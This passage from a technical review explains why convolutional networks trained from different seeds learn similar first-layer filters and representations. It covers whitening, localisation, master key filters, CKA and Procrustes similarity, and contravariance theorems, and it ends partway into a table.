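The labels affect this result only through b_i. Chowers and Weiss assume that no single component is correlated with the label, which is plausible because knowing how strongly a tiny patch varies along one wave says little about whether the picture shows a dog or a lorry. In CIFAR-10 and in ten classes of ImageNet, they found these correlations to be close to zero. But a finite training set always contains some accidental correlation, and its typical size is proportional to λ_i. Substituting this for b_i gives

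e_i = c · |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i,

where c is the same for every component. A further term depends on the starting weights and disappears as they become small. The content of the labels has dropped out of the formula, which explains why true and random labels lead to the same profile.

Consider two components, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 0.01, so that λ is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With η = 0.1 and c = 1, the formula gives these sensitivities:

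| Steps | Large component (λ² = 1) | Small component (λ² = 0.01) | Ratio, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | about 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 1 to 6.3 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1 to 10 |

The large component dominates the filters at first because they learn it faster. In the long run the small one dominates them, because the filters become sensitive to each component in inverse proportion to its typical size. The strength of the response to a component is the sensitivity multiplied by that size, which in the limit is 1 × 1 for the large component and 10 × 0.1 for the small one, so both contribute equally to the layer's output. This is called whitening. It removes redundancy in the sense Barlow had in mind, because after full whitening the responses at different positions are uncorrelated.

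Real training stops well before the limit. When it stops, the filters already weaken the slow waves, which have the largest variances, but are not yet sensitive to the fastest ones. They are therefore most sensitive to the waves in between, as in the trained networks.

The formula also fits ordinary networks, which do replace negative totals with zero. Chowers and Weiss kept η constant and chose the number of steps t that gave the best match. The formula's correlation with the measured profiles averaged 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 across five networks trained on ImageNet, compared with about 0.1 for untrained filters. They also measured the correlation between colours 10 pixels apart, which is above 0.5 in the original images. Random filters barely change it, but trained filters reduce it to about 0.2, so they partially whiten the images.

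Chowers and Weiss found stronger evidence by violating the assumption about labels. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly their patches varied along one chosen component and divided them into ten equal classes, so that the labels depended on that component. The correlation between the profiles for true and random labels fell to around zero. In another experiment, they did not change the labels but stretched every patch along one component, and the profile changed as the formula predicted.

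The theorem also assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated. This is clearly false for photographs, as the correlation above 0.5 at a distance of 10 pixels shows. The case for applying the formula to real networks therefore rests on the experiments, not the proof.

The same reasoning may help explain the colour detectors. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so overall brightness varies a lot and the differences between colours vary little. Whitening would make the filters more sensitive to those differences. However, Chowers and Weiss discuss their profiles in terms of frequency, and most theories of first-layer filters deal only with greyscale images. The explanation of colour detectors is therefore less developed than that of edge detectors.

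### Why individual filters are localised

An energy profile does not determine what any single filter looks like. A rotation can mix a set of Gabor filters into shapeless patterns without changing the profile. Whitening explains which frequencies the layer as a whole picks up, but not why its filters are small striped patches.

Whitening depends only on variances and covariances, and photographs have structure that these don't capture. If pixel values followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the mean and covariances would describe them completely. Photographs do not follow this distribution because they contain sharp edges. Olshausen and Field (1996) found that principal components, which also depend only on covariances, spread across an entire 8-by-8 patch and do not resemble a full set of simple cells.

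Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether this extra structure makes filters localised. They generated artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels with sharp-edged blotches, which were larger in one class than in the other. Then they trained a network of 100 neurons to tell the classes apart. Each neuron was connected to every pixel, so nothing in the design made the weights local. To measure how concentrated a neuron's weights were, they used the inverse participation ratio,

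IPR(w) = Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)².

The ratio is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/784, or about 0.0013, if it is spread evenly over the image. During training, about half the neurons became localised, and their ratios rose. The other half developed waves that covered the whole image.

For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariances, which looked like blurred versions of the originals. The network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its neurons became localised, and all of them learned combinations of waves that spread across the image. Since training in a linear network depends only on covariances, no theory of linear networks, including the formula for the energy profile, can explain the difference.

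A similar change occurs in networks trained on photographs. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer activations in three deep convolutional networks as they learned to classify ImageNet. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and high for a filter that responds very weakly to most patches but strongly to a few, as an edge detector does. The networks' excess kurtosis stayed near zero early in training, then rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, Gabor-like filters began to form at the same time. These filters resembled those that ICA learned from ImageNet patches, as one might expect, since ICA searches for directions in which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible.

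The timing suggests that the classifier picks up the same structure as ICA, but it doesn't explain how. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives an approximate equation for a single neuron early in training, on a task like Ingrosso and Goldt's. One term in the equation depends only on covariances and keeps the weights from growing too large. The other depends on the distribution of individual pixel values and can concentrate the weights in one place. Neither term rewards sparse activity, so a network can learn localised filters without a sparsity objective like that of sparse coding.

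The equation also predicts that some non-Gaussian data will not produce localised filters. For example, elliptical data, in which points of equal probability form ellipsoids, will not produce them even if the data has high kurtosis. Simulations with many neurons confirmed the prediction.

### Explanations from symmetry and convolution

Two other explanations are based on the network and its task rather than the statistics of images. The first is a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose output stays the same when a set of symmetries, such as rotations or shifts, is applied to the input. Under certain conditions, the weights of such a network must be waves of the kind used in Fourier analysis.

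The simplest case is a ring of d pixels and one neuron whose output is |w · x|, the size of its weighted sum. Suppose the output never changes when the picture x moves one place round the ring. Moving the picture one way has the same effect on the sum as moving the weights the other way, so the moved weights must give the same output as the original ones for every picture. This is possible only if moving the weights just multiplies them by some number c of size 1. After d moves the weights are back where they started, so cᵈ = 1. The weight for pixel g must then be

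w_g = u · exp(2πikg/d),

where i is the square root of −1, k is a whole number and u is a constant. This is a wave that completes k cycles round the ring. With four pixels, k = 1 and u = 1, the weights are 1, i, −1 and −i. For pixel values p, q, r and s the output is √((p − r)² + (q − s)²), and it stays the same if the values move round to s, p, q and r.

The general theorem covers any finite group of symmetries, meaning a finite set that includes every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. It requires that any two settings of the weights that have the same size and compute the same function differ only by a unitary transformation, the counterpart of a rotation for complex numbers. It also requires complex weights. With real weights, c in the example could only be 1 or −1, so the weights would either all be equal or alternate in sign. Marchetti and colleagues leave a version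 for real-valued networks to future work.

The theorem makes no assumption about the data, which explains why waves appear in networks trained on quite different data. But its waves fill the whole ring, while a Gabor filter fades out. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover localised filters. Ingrosso and Goldt trained networks on two datasets whose statistics stayed the same when the images were shifted. The networks learned localised filters only when the images had sharp edges, and the Gaussian images led only to spread-out waves.

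*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) proposes that first layers learn oriented filters because of convolution itself. A pure wave passing through a convolutional filter comes out as the same wave with a different height and phase, so waves are the natural units for describing what convolution does. A filter in a convolutional network covers only a small patch, and restricting a wave to a patch with a smooth window produces something like a Gabor function. On this account, the training images hardly matter. Hadji and Wildes cite 1986 work by Ralph Linsker in which a layered network with a different learning rule developed oriented filters from random noise.

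Their argument shows that Gabor filters are a convenient way to represent any image locally, but other sets of filters can represent it too, and Chowers and Weiss's frozen random filters worked almost as well. Convolution is not necessary either, since Ingrosso and Goldt's network had none, but it does ensure that each filter is small. Image statistics seem necessary to explain why the pattern is often localised even within that small window, because the principal components of the same patches are not localised.

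### Where the pattern weakens

Training data can make the pattern disappear. Localised filters did not form in networks trained on Gaussian images, and the usual energy profile changed when the labels depended on the strength of one component. Some learning methods also fail to produce the pattern. According to Lufkin and colleagues, principal component analysis, autoencoders without added constraints (networks trained to reproduce their input), and restricted Boltzmann machines (an older kind of unsupervised network) tend to learn weights that span the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt cite later studies in which autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines did learn localised filters, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

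Filter size also affects how closely first-layer filters resemble Gabor functions. Hadji and Wildes fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In the first layer, the fit was best for AlexNet, which has the largest filters, and worst for VGG16, which has the smallest. These are only 3 pixels wide, too narrow to show several stripes fading out towards the border.

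Edge detectors can also form in the second layer instead of the first. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, put a layer with a single filter in front of an ordinary convolutional network and trained it on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images. The single filter learned a round pattern with a centre and a surround of opposite sign, much like the patterns that cells respond to in the part of the brain that passes signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The Gabor-like edge detectors appeared in the next layer.

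The match between brains and algorithms is also imperfect. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites work by Dario Ringach, who compared the simple cells of macaque monkeys with the filters that ICA learns and found important differences in their structure.

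## How far shared filters extend beyond the first layer

From the second layer on, researchers can no longer compare whole filters directly, because a filter's inputs are the previous layer's output maps, called channels, and their order differs from one seed to the next. A 3-by-3 filter that receives 64 channels consists of 64 grids, one per channel. The nine weights in each grid form a spatial pattern, such as a left-to-right difference. The relative sizes and signs of the grids determine how the filter mixes the channels. Two networks could therefore share spatial patterns but mix channels differently.

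### Neuron families in InceptionV1

One way around the ordering problem is to work out what individual neurons detect, then look for the same detectors in other networks. Researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families whose members typically detect the same pattern in different orientations or colours.

| Layer | Typical new families |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts |
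| 2 | Edges regardless of exact position or which side is darker |
| 3 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| 4 | Larger curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency boundaries, absence of colour |
| 5 | Object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, crude heads |

Each layer combines the previous layer's detectors into new ones. First-layer Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, and a second-layer neuron that adds the outputs of both filters in a pair responds to an edge regardless of which side is darker. A fifth-layer curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors, arranged along an arc.

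High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that these detectors were a surprise, unlike curve detectors, which biologists had already found in the visual cortex of animals.

Olah and colleagues showed examples of both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365. They called this evidence "anecdotal", as it consists mainly of pictures of selected neurons, with no estimate of how many neurons in a layer have a counterpart in other networks. The families are also partly a matter of judgement. The researchers who defined them regarded some as real and others as categories of convenience, and spent only a few minutes on many neurons.

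The evidence about curve detectors within InceptionV1 is much better. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one neuron responded to them. The strongest activations came mostly from images with a curve in the right orientation. Drawings of curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and as an image was rotated, one neuron in the family stopped responding and the next became active. Weak activations are harder to interpret. Weighted by activation strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's response, although some of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labelling had missed. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set a network's weights by hand, and its curve neurons responded much like the learned ones.

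None of these tests compared networks. The strongest hint of a match between networks is what Cammarata and colleagues call combing, in which curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve. They saw combing in many models, including some trained on Places365. A shared, unexplained quirk is better evidence than a shared preference for curves, but the researchers still identified combing by looking at pictures.

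### Separating space from channels

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of whole layers instead of selected neurons. They trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet. In each layer, every pair of input and output channels has a grid of weights, and they calculated the covariance between grid positions across all pairs. The leading eigenvectors of this covariance are the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in the weights.

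From the second layer to the last, the leading eigenvectors looked the same. They grew slightly larger with depth, but the main difference between layers was how much each pattern contributed. The set also stayed the same when Guth and Ménard changed the filter size from 7 by 7 to 5 by 5 or 3 by 3, and when they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or shrunken ImageNet images. Training on random labels distorted it only slightly. The comparison was again made by eye, but this time the pictures summarised all the filters in a layer. Like the energy profile of a first layer, the eigenvectors don't determine the shape of any single filter.

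Guth and Ménard studied channel mixing separately by building a version of VGG with spatial filters fixed to the five leading patterns and their negatives. Training could change only how the network combined channels, yet the network kept most of its accuracy.

Comparing the channel weights of two such networks requires matching their inputs first. Let φ(x) be the representation that enters a layer of the first network and φ′(x) its counterpart in the second. Guth and Ménard found the rotation or reflection A that makes Aφ(x) fit φ′(x) best, as in Procrustes similarity. A neuron with weights w in the first network then corresponds to one with weights Aw in the second, because the two have nearly the same output:

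⟨Aw, φ′(x)⟩ ≈ ⟨Aw, Aφ(x)⟩ = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩.

If one network has a fur channel followed by a metal channel and the other has them in the opposite order, A swaps the two, and the weights (2, −1) become (−1, 2).

After this alignment they computed the covariance of the channel weights in each network, removed the part due to random starting weights, and compared the results C₁ and C₂ with the score

‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₁ / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂).

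Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the singular values and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose the first network's weights have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along another, while the second network has these variances swapped. The numerator is 2 + 2 = 4 and the denominator is 5, so the score is 0.8 even though the networks favour different directions. Guth and Ménard therefore rescaled the score so that a randomly rotated copy scores 0 and a fresh sample of neurons with the same covariance is expected to score 1.

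The networks in this comparison were trained on different subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all at 32 by 32 pixels. Two of the ImageNet subsets shared no classes. For every pair of datasets, the channel weights were similar across a range of layers, but the similarity decreased in layers closer to the classifier.

Training on random labels changed how networks combined channels much more than it changed their spatial patterns. Networks trained on true and random labels had a rescaled similarity of only about 0.2, while two networks trained on different random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer. So a network can learn the usual spatial patterns from random labels and still combine channels very differently.

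If no rotation makes two networks' representations match, no choice of the alignment matrix A will properly line up the next layer's weights. A low similarity score in a deeper layer may therefore reflect different inputs as well as different weights.

### Eight filters for every depth

Some networks separate space from channels by design. In a depthwise-separable network such as ConvNeXt, each channel X_j first passes through a single spatial filter K_j, in what is called a depthwise step. A pointwise step then mixes the results at each position:

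Y_i = Σ_j W_ij · (K_j ∗ X_j),

where ∗ means sliding the filter across the map and W_ij is the weight of channel j in output i. Researchers can look at K_j directly, even in the last layers.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues proposed that these spatial filters tend towards a few general sets, whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them and trained the rest of the network on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with filters learned from natural objects. It fell only to 86.2% when they shuffled the filters across layers. Accuracy did not drop when they filled the whole network with copies of the first three layers' filters.

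This is weaker evidence for shared filters than it appears, because the other weights could adapt to the filters during training. Guth and Ménard cite work in which networks performed about as well with spatial filters frozen at random values. A stricter test would replace the filters in a trained network and leave the other weights unchanged.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of filters that could replace the ones a network learns. They collected 7-by-7 filters from every layer of several trained networks and trained an autoencoder to compress each one into a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding 50 evenly spaced numbers gave them 50 candidate filters. They then replaced every learned filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match of the form a·f + b, where f is a candidate and a and b adjust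 its contrast and base level. They removed candidates one by one, always taking the one that mattered least for accuracy, and accuracy held up until about ten were left. A second round, which added candidates similar to the best ten, ended with eight.

Four of the eight filters subtract neighbouring values, each in a different direction. Two more measure broader horizontal and vertical differences, one compares a point with its surroundings, and one blurs slightly.

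Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced these learned shapes with formulas from scale-space theory, the study of images at different degrees of blur. If T(x, y) is a Gaussian blur, their idealised neighbour difference is T(x+1, y) − T(x, y), and their broader difference is (T(x+1, y) − T(x−1, y))/2. All the differences are horizontal or vertical, but a weighted sum of the two kinds gives the difference along any diagonal, so later mixing can supply the missing orientations.

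The table shows ImageNet accuracy for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which normally learns 6,624 depthwise filters. In the right-hand column, the rest of the network trained while the chosen filters stayed fixed.

| Depthwise filters | Replaced without retraining | Frozen during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned as usual | 83.0% (no replacement) | 82.8% (not frozen) |
| Eight found by the search | 76.7% | 82.7% |
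| Eight idealised filters | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Ten evenly spaced candidates | 1.0% | – |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | – |

The choice of patterns matters. Random filters are an easy baseline to beat, but the ten evenly spaced candidates also failed almost completely. The eight filters also worked in HorNet Small, which has a different structure and was not used in the search. Its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.1%. Still, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny lost about six percentage points, so its learned filters contain details that the network uses and the eight patterns lack. Most of that loss disappears after retraining, so the network can do without those details if its other weights adapt.

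Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to choose which of the eight idealised filters each channel received, and they took the other starting weights from a pretrained model. Their result is therefore better evidence for the shapes of the filters than for the idea that a network could start with no learned information.

### The same pattern on different channels

The ConvNeXt experiment copied only the spatial part of each filter. In a 2014 experiment, Jason Yosinski and colleagues copied complete filters, including their channel mixing, and the copied layers worked less well on a new task the deeper they were. This difference in method may explain why the results seem to conflict.

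The same spatial filter can help compute completely different features, depending on what its input channel represents. For example, a filter might subtract each value from its right-hand neighbour. If a row of an early channel records brightness as 0, 0, 1, 1, the output is 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks an edge between dark and light. If a late channel records the presence of a dog's head with the same four numbers, the output is the same, but the 1 marks the left-hand border of the head. Earlier mixing determines what each channel represents.

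Channel mixing also accounts for most of the weights. With 768 channels, as in the last stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a depthwise step with 7-by-7 filters has 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights. A pointwise step that keeps the number of channels the same has 768² = 589,824. The spatial filters hold only about 6% of the weights in these two steps, so two networks could have identical spatial filters and still differ in the other 94%.

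The fading similarity in VGG is better evidence than weight-freezing experiments that channel mixing becomes specialised. When Babaiee and colleagues froze the pointwise weights, accuracy dropped even if the weights came from a network trained on the same dataset, for example from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. Specialisation can't explain that drop, because the task hadn't changed. The researchers suspect that frozen pointwise weights make it hard for training to find depthwise filters that work with them.

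The architecture can produce a shared spatial pattern even in the last convolutional layer. *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes that consistently form there in vision networks with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before classification.

A neuron can detect a curve only if it combines channels for the right edge orientations at the right positions. Two networks with the same curve detector therefore share some channel mixing as well as a spatial pattern. This is consistent with the similarity between channel weights in the earlier layers of VGG, but nobody has yet tested the other neuron families as thoroughly as the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

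## How similarity changes with depth in vision networks

Comparing activations instead of weights avoids the problem of channel order, so researchers can measure similarity at any depth. In networks that differ only in their random seed, similarity is usually highest near the input and lower towards the output. But early layers are already somewhat similar before training, so the raw scores don't show at which depths training makes the networks more similar.

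### Early comparisons between seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different seeds, reaching accuracies of 58.65% to 58.84%. For every neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so the least correlated neurons seemed to exist in only one network. The average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth of five.

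A neuron without a counterpart can still represent something that the other network also represents. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that covers human faces with six neurons and another that does so with five. If every neuron must have its own partner, the sixth face neuron is paired with an almost unrelated one. Measures that compare whole layers avoid this problem.

Kornblith and colleagues used such measures on ten copies of a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same position. It was in 99.3% of cases with CKA and 45.4% with linear regression. With two versions of CCA, the figures were 1.4% and 10.6%, no better than guessing. The layers did correspond, but some of the measures then in use could not detect it. Layers also corresponded between networks of different depths, with the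 deeper network's extra layers fitting in between those of the shallower one. Only the early layers were similar between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100.

A correct match can have a low score, because the right layer only has to score higher than the others. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, each from a different random seed. For each layer, they computed the distance between the representations of every pair of 1,000 test images, and measured the similarity of two networks as the squared correlation between their distances. Similarity was high in the first layer and fell to 44% in the last. Changing the seed altered the representations about as much as training on a separate set of images from the same classes.

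The size of the drop depended on the distance measure, the training method and the network. With straight-line distances instead of distances based on correlation, the last layer scored 74%. Randomly switching off 60% of the neurons during training, a technique called dropout, raised the original 44% to about 65%. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, similarity was lowest in the first fully connected layer after the convolutional ones, at 62%, but rose again to 84% in the layer before the output.

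### Very wide and very deep networks

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds were more similar to each other when they were wider, and that early layers approached a CKA of 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Part of this increase in similarity may be an artefact, since Gröger and colleagues later showed that raw CKA rises with width even between unrelated layers.

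Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that extra width or depth can make later layers less similar between networks trained from different seeds. They trained ResNets of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and compared their layers using an unbiased version of CKA. In small networks, corresponding layers were similar across seeds. In very wide or very deep ones, a long run of later layers had almost the same representation as each other, a pattern the researchers call block structure. Every seed produced a block, but the representation inside it differed between seeds.

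Blocks form because a single principal component comes to dominate the representation, and layer after layer passes it on. CKA gives such a component a great deal of weight, as its formula shows when written in terms of principal components:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²)).

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance along component i of X, and uᵢ is the vector of the images' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. The primed symbols are the same quantities for Y. Suppose each of two layers has one component with λ = 10 and ten components with λ = 1. If the ten small components are identical in both layers but the large ones are unrelated, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 100 + 10, so CKA is about 0.09. The layers appear almost unrelated even though they share half their variance. Without the large components, their CKA would be 1.

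Two networks can therefore have a low similarity score inside a block even when their representations agree substantially in all but one direction. The block's layers also seem to contribute little to accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's representation, and accuracy barely improved from one layer of the block to the next. They could also remove some of these layers with little loss of accuracy.

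Narrower networks also developed blocks when trained on less data, so blocks depend on a network's capacity relative to its data, not on size alone. Outside the blocks, layers in wide networks were most similar to layers at about the same relative depth in deep networks.

### A comparison with three measures

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger networks. They trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks from different seeds on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each pair of layers, they fitted one representation to the other using three methods of different strictness: linear regression, Procrustes rotation and permutation matching. The score was the correlation between the two representations after fitting, averaged over five splits of the images.

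Finding the best rotation between two convolutional layers is impractical without first reducing their size, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of activations. A layer with 64 channels, each a map of 56 by 56 positions, has 200,704 activations per image. Kapoor and colleagues kept only the value at the centre of each map, which leaves 64 numbers per image. Their scores therefore compare what two networks represent at one place in the image, and may be too low if a feature sits slightly to one side in one of the networks. Using a randomly chosen position instead of the centre gave almost the same results.

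Similarity fell with depth on all three measures and both datasets. Kapoor and colleagues reported similarity above 0.5 in the deeper layers, but this can only apply to regression and Procrustes similarity, because the lowest-scoring layer of each ImageNet network scored between 0.20 and 0.29 under permutation matching. Networks of different architectures followed the same trend, and each layer was most similar to a layer at about the same relative depth in the other network. This correspondence also held under Procrustes similarity and a measure that matches individual neurons, whereas earlier evidence for it came mainly from more permissive measures.

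Similarity also falls with depth in networks trained without labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks with Momentum Contrast, a self-supervised method in which a network learns to recognise altered versions of the same image. Early layers were again the most similar. Both networks had the same training objective, so this result does not show what happens when the objectives differ.

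Two vision transformers trained from different seeds also became less similar with depth. Kapoor and colleagues compared their representations of a summary token, which gathers information from all the patches of the image. The rotation test showed that individual neurons match across seeds in convolutional networks but not in these transformers. This is likely because the convolutional networks replace negative totals with zero. For example, rotating two neurons' activations of (0, 1) by 45 degrees changes the first to −0.71, which such a layer could never produce. The only rotations or reflections that keep all non-negative activations non-negative are reorderings of the neurons. Vision transformers use a smoother function that allows negative values, so their activations can be rotated more freely.

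Similarity did not fall as clearly with depth in language models. Kapoor and colleagues compared several copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on a standard set of sentences. Similarity stayed high throughout the network, and layers at similar depths were most alike, even when one of the models was the smaller Pythia-70m. The pattern found in image networks therefore may not hold for language models.

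Similarity also seems to fall with depth in the human visual system. In brain scans of four people looking at the same 1,000 photographs, similarity between individuals fell from the first area of the visual cortex to the higher areas. Part of this drop could come from differences in anatomy or from errors in locating the same area in each brain.

### What training adds at each depth

To find out how much of this similarity was learned, Kapoor and colleagues also compared untrained networks, which have random weights. These generally scored lower. Training raised the average Procrustes similarity by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half.

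Raw similarity can therefore fall with depth while the share of it learned in training rises. Early layers are the most similar, but much of their similarity exists before training. In the first half of the network, the trained average is 145% higher than the untrained one, or about 2.5 times as large, so training accounts for 59% of the trained score. In the second half, the trained average is about 5.9 times the untrained one, so training accounts for 83%.

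These percentages may overstate the absolute difference, because the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting point. Suppose the trained averages were 0.8 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. The untrained averages would then be 0.33 and 0.10, so training would have added nearly the same amount to each half, 0.47 and 0.50. The second half gains more in absolute terms only if its trained average is more than about 71% of the first half's. The share of similarity that comes from learning therefore rises with depth, but the amount that training adds may not.

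The averages also obscure the earliest convolutional layers, where training hardly changed the similarity between seeds and sometimes reduced it. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers compute nearly linear functions of the pixels even with random weights, so a rotation can align two of them fairly well before training. Chowers and Weiss's finding that training changes first-layer filters a great deal is consistent with this, because a comparison of activations can give a high score to both random filters and edge detectors. A high first-layer score is therefore not evidence that both networks learned edge detectors, which researchers can establish only by looking at the filters.

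### Unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues next tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs, photographs with inverted colours, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Early layers were about as similar on these images as on ordinary photographs, but later layers were noticeably less similar.

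Later layers may be similar only on the kind of image the networks were trained on. If two networks had both learned a general concept of a dog, we might expect their later layers to represent a sketch of a dog similarly too. Another possibility is that later layers are similar when both networks recognise the object and differ when recognition fails. This would fit the finding that similarity in the later layers was higher on datasets where the networks were more accurate, a relationship that grew stronger with depth. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because altering the images also made them harder to classify. Under either explanation, the high similarity of late layers on familiar photographs can't be assumed to hold for other images.

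### Similarity after one pass through the data

Kapoor and colleagues measured Procrustes similarity after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training images. Most of the similarity appeared in the first epoch, and it then levelled off even though accuracy continued to improve. The first epoch also accounted for most of the rise when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one. The self-supervised networks and vision transformers showed the same pattern, apart from an artefact in the transformers' summary token.

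Similarity can even decline as training continues. Mehrer and colleagues found that similarity in the last layer of All-CNN-C was highest after the first epoch and then fell. Across epochs, similarity correlated with test accuracy at −0.91. In the Pythia models, similarity peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then stayed level or declined slightly, while prediction continued to improve up to 300 billion tokens.

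Kapoor and colleagues conclude that image statistics and architectural biases do more to make networks similar than the final solution to the task. The similarity appeared within the first epoch, which supports this, but that epoch is long and the training objective is already changing the weights during it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish when in the epoch the similarity appeared, and that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task.

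In Guth and Ménard's experiments with random labels, networks with no meaningful task in common still learned similar channel weights in many layers. Training on true labels led to weights that differed from those learned with random labels. These results suggest that both kinds of cause matter.

### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

Another explanation is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2021. It holds that a harder task leaves fewer ways for a network of a given size to solve it, so networks that succeed are more likely to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi proved a version of this idea in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

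The theorems by Yamins and Nayebi concern the total each neuron computes before the network replaces negative values with zero. Two layers match linearly if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one layer's totals into the other's without losing information. They match neuron by neuron if each neuron in one layer corresponds to a single neuron in the other, apart from scale. A linear match doesn't generally imply a neuron-by-neuron match, but Yamins and Nayebi proved that it does if the two networks match linearly in two successive layers and make real use of the neurons in the earlier one.

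Replacing negative totals with zero puts a bend in a neuron's output where its total crosses zero, and the proof depends on this bend. Suppose network A has two neurons with totals p and q, and network B has two with totals p + q and p − q. A linear map turns either pair of totals into the other. But A's outputs bend where p = 0 or q = 0, while B's bend where p + q = 0 or p − q = 0. A linear map can't move these bends, so the networks' outputs can't also match linearly if the next layer uses these neurons and the images include cases on both sides of each bend.

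This lets us define how hard a task is for a particular layer. Let m be the smallest number of these useful neurons that a network of the given design needs to reach a certain error. If the layer has d neurons and the network reaches that error, at least a fraction m/d of them must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if the task requires 60 useful neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the layer's neurons must match.

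A second theorem assumes a linear match in just one layer, at or near the end of the network. Under further assumptions, the neurons in the layer before it must match, then those in the layer before that, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The reasoning is that if two networks differed in an earlier layer in a way that mattered for the task, the difference would carry through to the end.

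The assumptions are demanding:

- The compared final layers must match linearly, or nearly so.
- Each layer must be minimal, which roughly means that its neurons compute distinct functions with no redundancy.
- The weights must not belong to a small exceptional set for which the argument fails. Such weights have probability zero if one picks weights at random from a continuous distribution, but training does not pick them at random.

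Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional set. They suspect many neurons in real networks are useful, partly because larger models continue to perform better.

When the final layers match only approximately, the guarantee weakens towards the input. Let e be the mismatch in the final compared layer s, and L_ℓ a limit on how much a mismatch can grow when we go back from layer ℓ + 1 to layer ℓ. For a layer r with d_r neurons, the share that match with accuracy θ is at least

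1 − e² · (L_r · L_{r+1} · … · L_{s−1})² / ((1 − θ)² · d_r),

provided e is small enough and the network's layers satisfy a further regularity condition. For illustration, take e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, layers of 100 neurons and every L equal to 2:

| Layers back from the final compared layer | Share guaranteed to match |
|---|---|
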